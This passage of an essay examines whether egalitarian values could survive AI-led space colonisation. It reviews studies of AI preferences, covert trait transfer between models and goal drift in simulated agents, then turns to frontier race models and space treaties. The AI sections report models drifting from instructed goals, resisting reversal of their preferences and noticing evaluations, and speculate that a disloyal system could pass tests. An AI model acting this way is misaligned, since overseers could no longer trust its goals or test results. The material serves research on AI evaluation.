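The checks are better evidence for the overall ranking than for the exchange rates, because an exchange rate magnifies small changes in utility. Suppose two countries have curves with the same slope, a = 0.5, and one curve is 1.15 higher on a utility scale that runs from about −3 to 3. The exchange rate is e^(1.15/0.5), or about ten to one. If a new wording narrowed the gap by 0.35, the rate would fall to about five to one, but the ranking of 500 outcomes would barely change.

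All the variations also kept the forced choice, so a model could not reply that two lives count equally and could only show it by splitting its answers evenly. The ten-to-one figure is reasonable evidence that GPT-4o's choices were unequal, but poor evidence of how unequal they were. The utilities also do not fully predict what a model does when it can answer freely. On open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option a little over 60 per cent of the time.

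### Training a model on a simulated assembly

Mazeika and colleagues also tried to replace a model's preferences with those of a simulated citizens' assembly. A real citizens' assembly is a group of people chosen by lot to represent the public. In the simulation, a large language model played six citizens for each question, whose age, job, income, home state and other details came from US census data. The researchers assigned each citizen to the Democrats or the Republicans at random. After the citizens voted, the researchers trained a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, to reproduce the split of votes on about 10,200 questions.

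The small model agreed with the assembly's majority on 73.2 per cent of 2,550 test questions before training and 90.6 per cent afterwards. Its answers to a separate set of policy questions also moved visibly towards the political centre.

This shows that ordinary training can shift a model's stated preferences towards a chosen target. But the test was fairly easy, because all the questions paired outcomes from the same set of 373. Each outcome appeared in about 68 questions on average, so the test outcomes had almost certainly appeared in training too. The citizens were all simulated, and they voted without debate. The score also measures agreement with the assembly, not equality. An assembly of Americans might well put American lives first, and a model trained on its votes would learn to do the same.

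### Values that pass between models

A colony would probably train new AI systems partly on material from its old ones. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues found that a trait can pass from one model to another through seemingly unrelated data. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes how Cloud's team told a "teacher" model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained a "student" model on the numbers alone. The student sometimes named the cat as its favourite animal and produced cat puns. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and also showed it in the open model Qwen2.5-7B. Another group found it in Google's Gemma 3.

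Cloud and colleagues saw the effect only when teacher and student shared a base model, the general-purpose model from which developers make more specialised ones. Their explanation is that two models with the same starting settings respond to training in matching ways. On this account, training the student to imitate the teacher's numbers moves its settings slightly towards the teacher's, so it also picks up the teacher's other habits. A student with different starting settings does not shift in this way, and the numbers themselves contain nothing about cats for it to learn.

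The 2026 paper disputes how general this is. Its title attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that saves computation by leaving the original model unchanged and adjusting a small set of added numbers. The paper tests the claim on open models because OpenAI does not publish how its training service works. If LoRA does cause the effect, a colony could avoid it by training its systems another way. Otherwise, in any institution built from copies of one founding model, an unwanted trait could pass between copies because of their shared base, through data that every inspector would consider harmless.

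### Goals under pressure

A model can also start with the right goal and move away from it during a task. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund, with instructions either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it owned. The models then received emails and news articles that favoured the other goal, but none that told them to change goals. For example, a model instructed to minimise emissions might receive messages from pension managers who needed higher returns.

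The drift score is the share of the budget that a model invests according to its goal without pressure, minus the share it invests that way under pressure. A fall from 80 to 60 per cent gives a score of 0.2. When the instructions only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for the emissions goal. When the instructions added that this was the model's "one and only goal", the drift nearly disappeared.

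In a harder version, the model had to pursue profit first, as a means, and then return to cutting emissions. An AI settling a star system would face a similar task, since it might spend decades mining and copying itself before it had anything to share out. Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought no unsuitable stocks in any of 240 runs, even after a first phase of more than 90,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). GPT-4o mini drifted badly after a first phase a quarter as long. Models failed to sell their old, polluting stocks more often than they bought new ones. The equivalent in a colony would be an AI that shared all new energy equally but never broke up the holdings built up during the growth phase.

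To find the cause, Arike and colleagues first replaced the profit phase with meaningless filler of the same length. Most drift scores dropped sharply, so distance from the original instructions was not the main problem. They then replaced the model's earlier replies with random text, and drift rose with the number of such replies. The models seem to have continued the pattern in the earlier replies, though the researchers call this evidence only suggestive.

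### Drift inherited from a weaker model

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Under pressure alone, all of them kept the profit goal almost perfectly for 30 steps. The researchers then had each model take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, and let the model see its full record. Qwen3 and the standard version of Gemini continued the drift. Versions that reason at length before answering resisted better, but only GPT-5.1 and its smaller relative GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the goal. In a longer test where the goal changed, only GPT-5.1 did so every time. Most of the others recognised the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but kept the wrong stocks they had inherited.

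These results somewhat support Finnveden and colleagues' suggestion to give hard decisions to a fresh copy of the AI and tell it only what it needs to know. A successor that reads the full record of its predecessor's work may continue its mistakes.

A second test was set in a hospital emergency room, where models were instructed to see insured patients before uninsured ones. They faced pressure to abandon this rule from dying patients and from messages urging them to treat the sickest first. Most of the newer models kept to the rule, though abandoning it would have meant giving priority to the worse off. Egalitarians would want a model's goal to be stable only after the goal is right, because a stable goal is only as fair as the instructions behind it.

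Both tests were small. Menon and colleagues ran each trading experiment ten times and each hospital experiment five times. Every step offered a choice between two clear goals. Those goals came from written instructions, whereas a colony would depend mostly on goals its AI had learned in training.

### A model of changing norms

The experiments above treat drift as failure. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) examine the opposite danger, that an AI holds people to values they would otherwise have outgrown. They use a mathematical model and simulations, not tests on real people or AI systems.

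Each person in the model has a personal assistant. V stands for the person's values, M for the assistant's picture of those values, and E for the values that would work best in present circumstances. All three are positions in the same space. Leaving out social influence and random exploration, the values change at each step by

change in V = α(M − V) + w(E − V)
change in M = λ(V − M).

Here w is how fast people learn from their circumstances, λ is how fast the assistant updates its picture, and α is how strongly the assistant pulls its user towards that picture. Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength", though it is really a measure of influence. Because M is built from the past, the assistant always pulls backwards. When circumstances drift at a steady rate, people end up a fixed number of steps behind, equal to

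(1 + α/λ) / w.

The study's default settings are w = 0.05 and α = λ = 0.1. The table gives the lag for these and some other values, and the time people would need to close half the gap after a sudden change.

| | α | λ | Steps behind a steady drift | Steps to close half the gap after a shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0 | – | 20 | 14 |
| Default assistant | 0.1 | 0.1 | 40 | 25 |
| Strong pull, slow updating | 0.5 | 0.1 | 120 | 80 |
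| Strong pull, fast updating | 0.5 | 0.5 | 40 | 27 |

People have little reason to drop a strong, slow assistant. In the model, they use it less when M and V differ, not when both are out of date, so they keep using an assistant that shares their errors. The whole society can also adapt more slowly. If institutions follow public opinion as fast as individuals learn, norms change at half the outside pace without assistants, a third with the default assistant, and a seventh with the strong, slow one.

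Most of what Tomašev and colleagues call value lock-in here is delay. They prove that in the basic model the effect of any shock eventually dies away, so people catch up once circumstances settle. Permanent lock-in requires an added mechanism. In one extension of the model, the assistant filters what its user learns about the world. As the filter approaches total control, learning from experience stops and the lag grows without limit.

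In another extension, the developer gives every assistant a fixed set of values, which is closer to what the sender of a probe would do. If these values influence the assistant as strongly as the user does, and the other settings stay at their defaults, the user's values settle halfway between the developer's values and those that suit the user's circumstances. They stay there as long as both remain the same. Two communities with opposite needs and no contact would end up with values half as far apart as those that suit their circumstances.

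As a remedy, Tomašev and colleagues propose an assistant that adapts to its user. When the user falls behind the times, the assistant would weaken its pull and update its picture faster. This requires measuring E, and they concede that a real system would have to rely on indirect signs.

The argument also assumes that E is worth following. If slaveholding districts outgrew their neighbours, a free district that took up slavery would count as having adapted well under the model. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this problem and note that an anchor to older values could protect people against an erosion of human rights. They limit their results to timescales within a generation because the simulated population has no births or deaths. The study explains how a fixed AI could hold values back, but it therefore does not support forecasts for a colony over thousands of years.

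### From language models to a superintelligence

Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had more consistent preferences, resembled one another more closely and were less favourable to futures in which their own preferences were reversed. If these trends continued, a superintelligence would hold firm values and resist correction. But the newest models tested were from 2024, and the researchers say their results do not show that those models actively resist changes to their values. The trends also do not indicate which values a superintelligence would have.

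More capable models do not always drift less. When instructions to maximise profit were weak, the two more capable models in Arike and colleagues' study drifted furthest. Claude Sonnet 4.5, though much newer than GPT-4o mini, struggled in several of Menon and colleagues' tests. A superintelligence might also not be a language model. If it kept its goals in a separate file, as in Buhler's example, evidence about models that copy patterns from their own transcripts would hardly apply to it.

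Good behaviour in a test becomes weaker evidence as systems get more capable. Menon and colleagues saw transcripts in which models remarked that they were being evaluated. A superintelligence could presumably tell more often when it was being tested, which would help a disloyal one pass.

Even a sound test can rule out only fairly common failures. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no wrong purchases in 240 runs, but at the usual 95 per cent confidence, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1.2 per cent per run. The shared fault in the five-copy example had a one in a billion chance of occurring each year. Ruling out a fault that rare by testing alone would take about three billion years of operation without a failure. Running many copies at once would reduce the time needed, but only for faults that occur independently in each copy.

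## An open race and the drift of values

An AI that keeps its goals perfectly can still fail to spread them if settlers with other goals reach the stars first. The danger is greatest in an open race, where no common authority assigns territory and whoever lands at a star first keeps it. Egalitarians could lose such a race to outside rivals, or to their own descendants if some colonies came to care less about equality and expanded faster.

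### How the frontier selects for speed

Robin Hanson, the economist who doubted that it would be practical for rulers to lock in their values, had modelled this kind of race more than twenty years earlier. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), small craft that he calls seeds land at stars, build up an economy there and eventually launch more seeds. He assumes that colonies have different wishes and act on them, and that nobody enforces claims to empty stars. He thinks enforcement would be especially hard against craft moving at a large fraction of light speed.

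A line of colonies advances at an average speed of

x / (s + x/v),

where x is the length of each hop, v the speed in flight and s the time spent at each stop. Suppose two groups make hops of 100 light years at half the speed of light, so that each flight takes 200 years. One group puts everything it produces into growth and can launch after 45 years. The other gives a tenth of its output to its worst-off members, grows nine-tenths as fast and needs 50 years. After 1,000 hops, roughly the width of the Milky Way, the second group is 5,000 years behind and finds the good stars occupied.

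Nobody in this invented example has to care about speed. The faster group may have neglected its poor for quite different reasons, but its descendants are the ones at the frontier. *The Great Filter*, another of Hanson's papers, says more simply that colonists who travel too slowly or linger too long become outnumbered.

The pressure continues until frontier colonies have nothing to spare. In the 1998 model, the number of new colonies that each colony founds is

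G = R / (C · A),

where R is the resources it has built up, C the cost of a seed, and A the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the trip. If G were above 1, some colonies could use the surplus to launch earlier or fly farther, and would pull ahead. At a stable frontier G is therefore exactly 1, and however many seeds a colony launches, only one on average founds another colony. The best plan is to reinvest everything until local growth slows, then spend nearly all the capital on seeds at once. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Settlers who fall behind mostly try to catch up, and few stay to build a lasting civilisation.

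This prediction depends on settlers differing from one another, passing their traits on, and going through many generations of settlement. In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) also assumes that no seed can reliably cross a million light years in one voyage. He gives at least a 5 per cent chance that the chapter's assumptions will fit at least 5 per cent of humanity's descendants a million years from now.

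That last assumption does not hold for Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, because its probes fly straight to other galaxies and need only two or three generations. If half of all colonies start out egalitarian and the other half found 10 per cent more new colonies in each generation, fewer than 1 per cent of the newest colonies are egalitarian after 50 generations, but 43 per cent still are after three. Sandberg (2018) makes the general point in *Space races* that evolutionary pressure has much less opportunity to act over a few long flights. But a race between groups that already differ at launch can be over in a single generation.

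### Probes at 98 and 99 per cent of light speed

In a simple example, two groups launch probes from the same place on the same day. One group's probes travel at 99 per cent of light speed and the other's at 98 per cent. The example ignores the expansion of the universe and any time spent on stops.

The volume a group can reach in a given time grows with the cube of its speed. With no rival, the slower group would reach

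(0.98 / 0.99)³ ≈ 0.97

of what the faster group could, or 3 per cent less. To a target L light years away, its probes take L/0.98 years instead of L/0.99, which makes them late by about L/97 years.

| Destination | Distance in light years | Delay of the slower probe |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest star | 4.2 | 16 days |
| Far side of a galaxy like the Milky Way | 100,000 | 1,000 years |
| Andromeda | 2.5 million | 26,000 years |
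| A remote galaxy | 1 billion | 10.3 million years |

If the two groups have agreed to take half the galaxies each, these delays matter little. The slower group still gets every galaxy in its half, about 1 per cent later than it would with faster probes, and a galaxy will still be there after a delay of ten million years.

If the first group to arrive keeps the territory and both groups leave at the same time, the slower one gets nothing. It reaches the nearest star sixteen days late and the remote galaxy ten million years late, and loses both. A head start helps the slower group only nearby. With one year, it wins the stars within 97 light years. With a thousand years, it could take the whole Milky Way but would still lose Andromeda.

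The faster starter does not always win. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80 per cent of a solar system's resources sends probes 200 light years at 83 per cent of light speed, which takes 240 years. Its rival can reach only 55 per cent of light speed and would need 361 years. But if the rival first settles nearby stars and uses their resources for a faster launch, it can arrive in 214 years. It wins this way only if it spends between 7 and 40 years gathering resources. Dust may also impose a top speed on everyone. Once both groups reach it, a one per cent gap disappears, and the winner may be whichever group's probe happens to survive the trip.

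### Expanding first and pursuing values later

The threat that an open race poses to egalitarian values therefore depends on how much those values slow a probe. Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, has argued that they need hardly slow it. A self-copying probe has to carry an AI, star maps and a vast store of technical knowledge anyway. Instructions to create good lives at the end of the expansion might add a billionth to the data and cut the speed by a trillionth. Over ten billion light years, that would delay the probe by less than four days. Patient settlers could race as hard as anyone until they had taken the last galaxies within reach, and then turn to what they valued.

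Shulman's figures are guesses, but geometry supports the conclusion if they are anywhere near right. Suppose the two groups instead start ten light years apart. If one travels at 98 per cent of light speed and the other at 99 per cent, the slower group can claim a ball of stars about 490 light years in radius before the faster group's probes surround it. If their speeds differed by only one part in a trillion, the ball's radius would be about five trillion light years, hundreds of times the distance to the edge of the reachable universe, so the groups would split the territory almost evenly. In endless space, the faster group would eventually enclose the slower one even with that tiny advantage.

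Hanson partly agrees. In his 2008 chapter, he argues that selection works only weakly against leaving a few settlers at each star, since this diverts very little from the race. He also assumes that defenders have the advantage, so those settlers can keep their star indefinitely. Long after the frontier has passed, the character of a region would depend on whoever stayed, and their values could be more or less arbitrary. Egalitarians would then have a chance to shape any region where they had held part of the frontier.

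But they would need a goal that lasted through the race, and some of the models that Arike and colleagues tested failed to return to their goal after a first phase of profit-seeking. A colony's AI might have to wait billions of years before making a similar switch.

Shulman's argument is a case of what the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, following an essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, calls the strategy-stealing assumption. The assumption is that agents with good values can copy whatever their rivals do, and differ only in how they use their winnings. *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025) examines when this fails. Carlsmith treats races that every racer would prefer to avoid as a separate problem. In such a race, two groups that are both wasting stars on speed and would both like to stop can gain from a binding agreement.

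No such bargain is possible with what Carlsmith calls locusts, settlers who want only to grow and consume as fast as they can. A locust would burn a galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent sooner. Anyone who wanted to use the galaxy for something else could keep up only by burning it too. Good values might also lose because they forbid lying and cheating, or because they require people to protect frail human bodies. Rivals could save resources by not guarding against value drift, or by never stopping to ask whether their methods were wrong. Carlsmith offers these as possibilities and does not claim to know the physics that would decide them. He says the classic remedy is to prevent or limit the competition.

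Sandberg's calculations are fairly reassuring about waste. The resources needed to reach the highest practical speed are very small compared with those of the region that the probes can reach. Large-scale waste would require something more, such as rivals at the speed limit launching ever more probes to improve their odds of arriving first. But using little fuel doesn't help a group that arrives second. Sandberg also warns that bad rules at the start, or early conflicts, could still lead settlers to use up resources that would be worth vastly more in the far future.

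### Whether scattered settlements would fight

Settlements might also fight one another after the race. The philosopher Émile Torres argued in 2018 that expansion would produce many posthuman species with different bodies, minds, religions and politics, and that they would live in constant fear of one another or at war. Torres regards this as a suffering risk, meaning a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond all that has occurred on Earth. This summary follows Ćirković's reply, *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, which calls the argument serious but unpersuasive.

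Ćirković, an astronomer, objects first to the idea of war between stars. Distance would favour the defender, who could also, if desperate, destroy whatever the attacker had come to take. Billions of undefended stars would be easier targets. Torres had imagined a weapon that could destroy a galaxy, and Ćirković calculates what it would require. Separating the Milky Way's stars from one another would mean converting the entire mass of more than 3,000 suns into energy, and would take at least tens of millions of years.

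He also argues that aggression is a legacy of natural selection, which minds living as software could leave behind because they would have no genes to pass on and no need to fight for food or mates. Hanson (2003) had taken the opposite view in a mailing-list post, writing that nobody takes over evolution in the long run unless someone controls the whole universe.

Hanson has the stronger argument about selection. Software minds that copy themselves still differ, pass on their traits and multiply at different rates, which is all that selection requires. Ćirković relies on the same logic elsewhere in the paper, when he predicts that an AI devoted to making spaceships would defeat one devoted to making paperclips and fill the universe with its own values. Ćirković is more persuasive against the assumption that future minds would share human tempers, since a colony could expand relentlessly without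 hating anybody.

The political scientist Daniel Deudney's *Dark Skies* (2020) is mainly about the solar system. Deudney warns that colonies could fight over resources or steer asteroids into one another's worlds, and that fear of such attacks could turn even a free government on Earth into a tyranny. He would put off settlement for at least several centuries. Crawford (2022), in *Brightening the Skies*, accepts the dangers but proposes a federal government that would grow with the settlements. Each colony would run its own affairs, while the federation kept the peace and guaranteed everyone's rights from the colony's founding.

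Crawford's model is the United States, which grew from 13 states to 50 with one civil war and without any state becoming totalitarian. He answers the objection that the solar system is too big by pointing out that a signal needs at most about 20 minutes to reach Mars and 5 hours to reach Pluto, whereas a letter from New Hampshire to Georgia in 1787 could take weeks. The example is less encouraging as a precedent for equal standing, because the constitution left slavery unresolved, as Crawford acknowledges, and several of the new states joined as slave states.

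His comparison also shows where the proposal stops working. Messages between stars take years at best. If Earth sends an order ten years after launching a probe at 99 per cent of light speed, the order reaches the probe a thousand years after launch. Ćirković accepts that delays of millennia or more could bring at least some of the consequences Torres fears. A federation could therefore do the most good in the solar system, where distance poses the least danger. Farther out, settlers would have to take the means of enforcement with them, perhaps as an AI on every probe.

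### Selection, persuasion and reflection

Selection can cause values to drift even if no colony changes its own. In the example with 50 generations, every egalitarian colony stayed egalitarian, but egalitarian colonies became a tiny minority because the others multiplied faster. Error correction cannot prevent this. Faithful copying even strengthens selection between groups, because the descendants of fast expanders reliably remain fast expanders. Error correction helps only within a single group, where it stops new variants from arising.

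Persuasion changes the values of existing colonies, and it can spread at the speed of light. A colony safe from invasion might still receive a broadcast that convinced its people, or its AI, that equality was a mistake. Ćirković expects harmful ideas to spread by signal far more easily than by conquest, but he also expects defences to improve, as they have against computer viruses. Carlsmith worries that it may be easier to win converts to some values than to others, whatever their merits.

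Reflection can change a colony's values without any outside pressure. For example, settlers might debate whether copied minds should vote and decide to let them. This counts as drift only if the founders would not have endorsed the process. If colonies that stop to reflect fall behind, as Carlsmith's point about caution suggests, a long race will select for colonies that don't, and they will hold the frontier.

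Reserving territory removes much of the reward for speed and so weakens selection, but it doesn't block broadcasts. Filtering incoming signals might protect a colony from manipulation, but it could also keep out good arguments.

### Whether fairness is more exposed than other values

Shulman's reply works best for values that settlers can act on later. Someone who wants as many happy lives as possible can spend a billion years claiming galaxies and create the lives afterwards. Fairness between living people is harder to postpone, because a colony that neglects a settler who dies in its first century cannot make up for it by sharing equally later.

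Whether fairness slows egalitarians in the race depends on who lives at the frontier. If the probes carry only machines that feel nothing, nobody there can be treated unfairly, so egalitarians can race at full speed and introduce equality when people arrive. Fairness is then no more at risk than any other value. If the frontier has human settlers, or AI systems whose welfare counts, each year of treating them fairly may slow egalitarians down.

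How much fairness sets a colony back in a race depends on what fairness means. Giving priority to the worse off puts a colony at a disadvantage because it moves resources from growth to care, as in the example with the 50-year stops. Equal shares need not slow a colony if the owners reinvest them, since the same capital is in use whoever owns it. Equal standing could slow a colony if settlers had to vote on every launch, and the majority might prefer to build a hospital instead. Fairness towards rivals is the most vulnerable to competition where the first arrival keeps the territory, because a group that leaves others their share gives up stars that a less scrupulous group will take.

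Leisure, beauty and care for the weak also use resources along the way, so selection threatens them for the same reason. But some kinds of fairness might help a group compete. Hanson suggests that an intense race could favour "threads", lines of colonies that cooperate over many generations, avoid sending seeds to the same star and keep outsiders away. Fair dealing among members could plausibly hold a thread together, though Hanson does not say this. If so, selection would favour colonies that shared fairly with each other and excluded everyone else.

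## The space treaties as an attempt to write equality into law

Since the 1960s, governments have used treaties to try to keep space from becoming an open race. These treaties are the main attempt so far to extend an egalitarian norm beyond Earth by law. Their six-decade history is short compared with a voyage between stars, but long enough to show how the norm fared once mining began to look profitable.

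### What the Outer Space Treaty guarantees

The Outer Space Treaty opened for signature in January 1967 and came into force that October. UNOOSA, the United Nations Office for Outer Space Affairs, traces most of it to a declaration the General Assembly adopted in 1963. Article I of *The 1967 Outer Space Treaty* (1967) requires states to explore and use space "for the benefit and in the interests of all countries", whatever their level of economic or scientific development. It also makes these activities "the province of all mankind" and gives all states free access to every part of the moon and other celestial bodies. Article II forbids national appropriation by claim of sovereignty, use, occupation or any other means.

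These rules mostly give states equal standing. Bolivia has the same right to land on the moon as the United States, though only the United States has rockets that can get there. The treaty doesn't define a benefit, set a percentage or create a body to collect and pay out money, although its benefit clause sounds more like a promise of shares. A government could claim to have met the duty by publishing its photographs of Mars, or because its companies sell asteroid metal, which makes the metal cheaper for everyone. The clause's meaning was still unsettled when Töpfer wrote *For the Benefit of All Peoples* (2026), a master's thesis devoted to interpreting that one paragraph.

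### Common heritage in the Moon Agreement

The UN General Assembly's *Agreement Governing the Activities of States on the Moon* (1979), usually called the Moon Agreement, goes further. It covers the moon and every other body in the solar system except Earth, and declares them and their natural resources "the common heritage of mankind". No state, company or person can own any part of the surface or subsurface, or any natural resources "in place". When mining is about to become feasible, the parties have to set up an international regime to govern it, and one of the regime's main purposes must be "an equitable sharing" of the benefits among the parties.

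Article 11 of the Moon Agreement calls for equitable sharing of the benefits from lunar resources, which need not mean equal sharing. It gives special consideration both to the needs of developing countries and to the efforts of countries that contributed to exploring the moon. Suppose a lunar mine earns $90 million, and three countries want a share: the one that built the mine, a poor one that contributed nothing and a rich one that contributed nothing. Equal shares would give each $30 million. But the poor country could cite its needs to ask for most of the money, and the builder could cite its efforts to ask for the same. The article doesn't rank either claim above the other.

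The sharing is also between states rather than individuals. If Uruguay and the Philippines, both early members, each received $1 billion, that would be about $290 per Uruguayan and $9 per Filipino.

The agreement also leaves the timing open, since no body is assigned to declare that mining is about to become feasible. Until then, parties on scientific missions may collect samples and use lunar material in quantities "appropriate for the support of their missions". That limit is sensible for a crew that needs water, but it would hardly restrain a self-copying probe whose mission is to turn local material into more probes.

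### Why so few states joined

The Moon Agreement needed only five ratifications to take effect but did not get them until 1984. The United Nations' record lists the five countries as Austria, Chile, the Netherlands, the Philippines and Uruguay, none of which could reach the moon. UNOOSA's *Status of International Agreements relating to activities in outer space* (2025) lists 17 parties to the agreement as of 1 January 2025, compared with 116 for the Outer Space Treaty.

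LegaCarta's *Agreement governing the Activities of States on the Moon*, an entry in a treaty database, attributes the absence of the United States and Russia from the treaty mainly to the common-heritage clause. Spacefaring countries had reason to dislike the clause because they would pay for the rockets and the failed missions, then share the gains under rules that other countries would help write. Investors also could not work out in advance what share of the gains a mining company would keep.

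The space lawyers Jakhu, Hobe and Freeland (2010) think most of the criticism is unjustified. They argue that legal principles for the moon are needed to attract large investments as well as to prevent conflict. Clear rules would probably help investors, but the agreement postpones the rule investors would most want to know.

The costs to miners don't explain why well over a hundred countries with no prospect of mining the moon also stayed out, since they stood to receive a share and pay little. Perhaps they saw that the share would be worthless unless the countries able to mine joined too.

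Common heritage has been more widely accepted outside space law. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea applies it to the deep seabed, after eight years of negotiations that were largely about how to put it into practice. Most countries have joined the convention, although many rich ones waited for a 1994 agreement that relaxed the mining rules. The idea could therefore attract wide support, but on terms that demanded less of the likely miners.

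### National laws and the Artemis Accords

The US Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act of 2015 entitles a US citizen or company that recovers a space resource to own, use and sell it, subject to the country's international obligations. The act does not require them to share the proceeds. Congress also stated in the act that the United States was not claiming sovereignty over any celestial body. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan later passed laws that allow private ownership of space resources. In April 2020, a US executive order stated that the country does not view outer space as a global commons.

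Later that year, the United States and seven other countries established the Artemis Accords, a set of non-binding principles for exploring the moon, Mars and beyond. NASA lists the commitments as peaceful and transparent exploration, aid to those in need, access to scientific data, non-interference with others' activities and the preservation of historic sites. They do not include sharing profits. Signatories also affirm that extracting resources "does not inherently constitute national appropriation", and they provide for safety zones, areas around a site where others should coordinate before operating.

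The Accords grew quickly. Tech Times' *Artemis Accords Update* (2026) listed 65 signatories in May, and Vietnam became the 78th in October. The May list includes all five countries that brought the Moon Agreement into force, but not Russia or China. Signing doesn't release a country from the Moon Agreement, but it suggests that even the first supporters of common heritage were unwilling to stay outside a group built around another approach.

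| | Outer Space Treaty | Moon Agreement | Artemis Accords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 116 (January 2025) | 17 (January 2025) | 78 (October 2026) |
| Legally binding | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sharing of gains | General duty to benefit all countries | "Equitable sharing" under a future regime | No duty to share profits |
| Ownership of resources | No express rule | None while "in place" | Extraction not in itself appropriation |
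| Reach | All of outer space | Solar system except Earth | Moon, Mars, comets and asteroids |

### Whether a miner can own what it digs up

The case for private rights starts from the word "use" in the 1967 treaty, which allows every state to use the moon. A base that melts ice for drinking water uses the ice up. If this is legal, the base must have some right to the water in its tank, or a rival could take it. Article II bans the appropriation of places, which doesn't include a tank of water. Similarly, a fishing crew owns the fish it catches on the high seas even though no country owns the water.

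The Moon Agreement, though written to restrain mining, supports this reading. It bans ownership of resources "in place", which would hardly have been necessary if the 1967 treaty already banned ownership of resources altogether. The words "in place" also suggest that ice can have a different legal status after somebody has removed it. The US act of 2015 is consistent with this, because a company's right begins only when it has obtained the material. A large group of states supports the same reading through the Accords, but Russia and China have not endorsed it, so it lacks the agreement of all the treaty's parties.

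Opponents can point out that Article II also covers appropriation by use and "by any other means". The moon's ice lies mostly in dark craters near the poles. A company that dug out all the ice in one crater, behind a safety zone, would have taken everything of value in it without ever claiming the crater. Unlike fish, the ice would not replenish itself. The benefit clause is also a duty, and it is hard to think of anything it forbids if it permits a rule that gives the ice to whoever arrives first, since that rule mainly benefits countries that already have rockets.

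The permissive reading, that extracting resources is not appropriation, is better for a few tanks of water, because without it nobody could lawfully run a base. It is much less plausible at the scale of AI-run industry. The machines Armstrong and Sandberg propose would use up Mercury in about 31 years. If extraction never counts as appropriation, their owner could take the entire planet one load at a time without breaking the ban on owning planets. The word "inherently" in the Artemis Accords leaves room for a limit on how much can be extracted before it counts as appropriation, but states have not agreed on one.

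### The United Nations talks in 2026

A working group of the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS) is trying to agree on principles for space resources. Freeland, one of the lawyers who had defended the Moon Agreement, chairs the group. A first text, COPUOS's *Initial draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities* (2025), came out in March 2025. COPUOS's *Updated Initial draft set of recommended principles* (2025) shows in blue the additions that states had proposed but not yet discussed in detail.

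States broadly agreed that the Outer Space Treaty and its ban on appropriation apply, according to the Open Lunar Foundation's *UNCOPUOS Legal Subcommittee 2025 Updates* (2025), which called the progress modest. They disagreed about what the ban means for mining. Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025) quotes a proposed principle that repeats the Accords' wording on extraction. Some of the principle's text was still in brackets, which usually means negotiators have not agreed on it. One bracketed phrase would make the sentence subject to other principles in the draft, and another would extend it from extracting resources to using them. The United Nations' *Outer Space* transcript for 2025 records that Mexico, which belongs to both the Moon Agreement and the Accords, insisted on shared benefit as well as non-appropriation.

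According to the 2026 transcript of *Outer Space*, the working group plans to produce a consolidated draft by early September 2026 and hold up to six further meetings, starting on 24 September. It hopes to reach consensus by 2027. Even then, the result would be recommendations, so a country that disliked a sharing rule could ignore it without breaking a treaty.

### What weakened the norm

No government has claimed sovereignty over the moon or a planet since the Outer Space Treaty banned such claims in 1967, although the ban has been easy to obey while nobody could occupy either. The equal-benefit norm has survived mainly as general language. It lost support when the Moon Agreement turned it into a duty to share, which suggests that the vague wording of the Outer Space Treaty helped that treaty gain members. Two treaties are a small sample, however, and the Moon Agreement also added other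 obligations, such as periodic reports on any moon mission lasting more than sixty days.

Weak enforcement is a less convincing explanation for the sharing rule's failure. The rule failed when states decided which treaties to join, and no commercial mine has yet opened on the moon or an asteroid, so nobody has had profits to withhold. Enforcement is weak, however. The Moon Agreement has no court or penalties. Its parties can visit one another's stations after reasonable notice and request consultations, and if talks fail, they must settle the dispute by peaceful means of their own choice. Any party to the Outer Space Treaty can also leave it on a year's notice.

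Interests explain more, and they now include spreading particular values. *The American Declaration of Freedom in Space* (2026), a White House proclamation of 3 November, says it is America's destiny to expand its frontiers beyond Earth. Dinner, in *Trump declares 'American space superiority for all eternity' in election night proclamation* (2026), reports that the proclamation describes space as the "province of all humans", close to the treaty's phrase, but also asserts a right of Americans to settle the solar system under US law. It pledges to carry faith, freedom and individual liberty into an interplanetary civilisation, and declares that "the nation that leads in space will shape the future of humanity". The proclamation has little legal effect because it creates no programmes and gives agencies no orders, but it shows how easily a government can combine the treaty's language of equal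 access with a plan to spread its own values.

### Whether any rule reaches other stars

The Outer Space Treaty has no outer limit, so a star system in Andromeda, like the moon, is open to all states and cannot be claimed by any of them. The Moon Agreement, the only space treaty with a sharing rule, applies only within the solar system. The US proclamation refers to future settlement of the solar system and beyond, as Smith notes in *Trump Issues "American Declaration of Freedom in Space"* (2026), but it could not extend the Moon Agreement's sharing rule to other stars even if that were the intent.

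Both treaties bind states, which are responsible for what their companies do in space and keep jurisdiction over the objects they launch. Under the most natural reading, an AI on a probe would therefore be equipment, and the launching state would be responsible for its conduct. This reading is harder to apply once the probe reaches its destination and builds copies of itself from a local asteroid, because nobody launched the copies from Earth. A lawyer could argue that the state is still responsible for them because they result from its national activity, but neither treaty has a rule about machines that build other machines.

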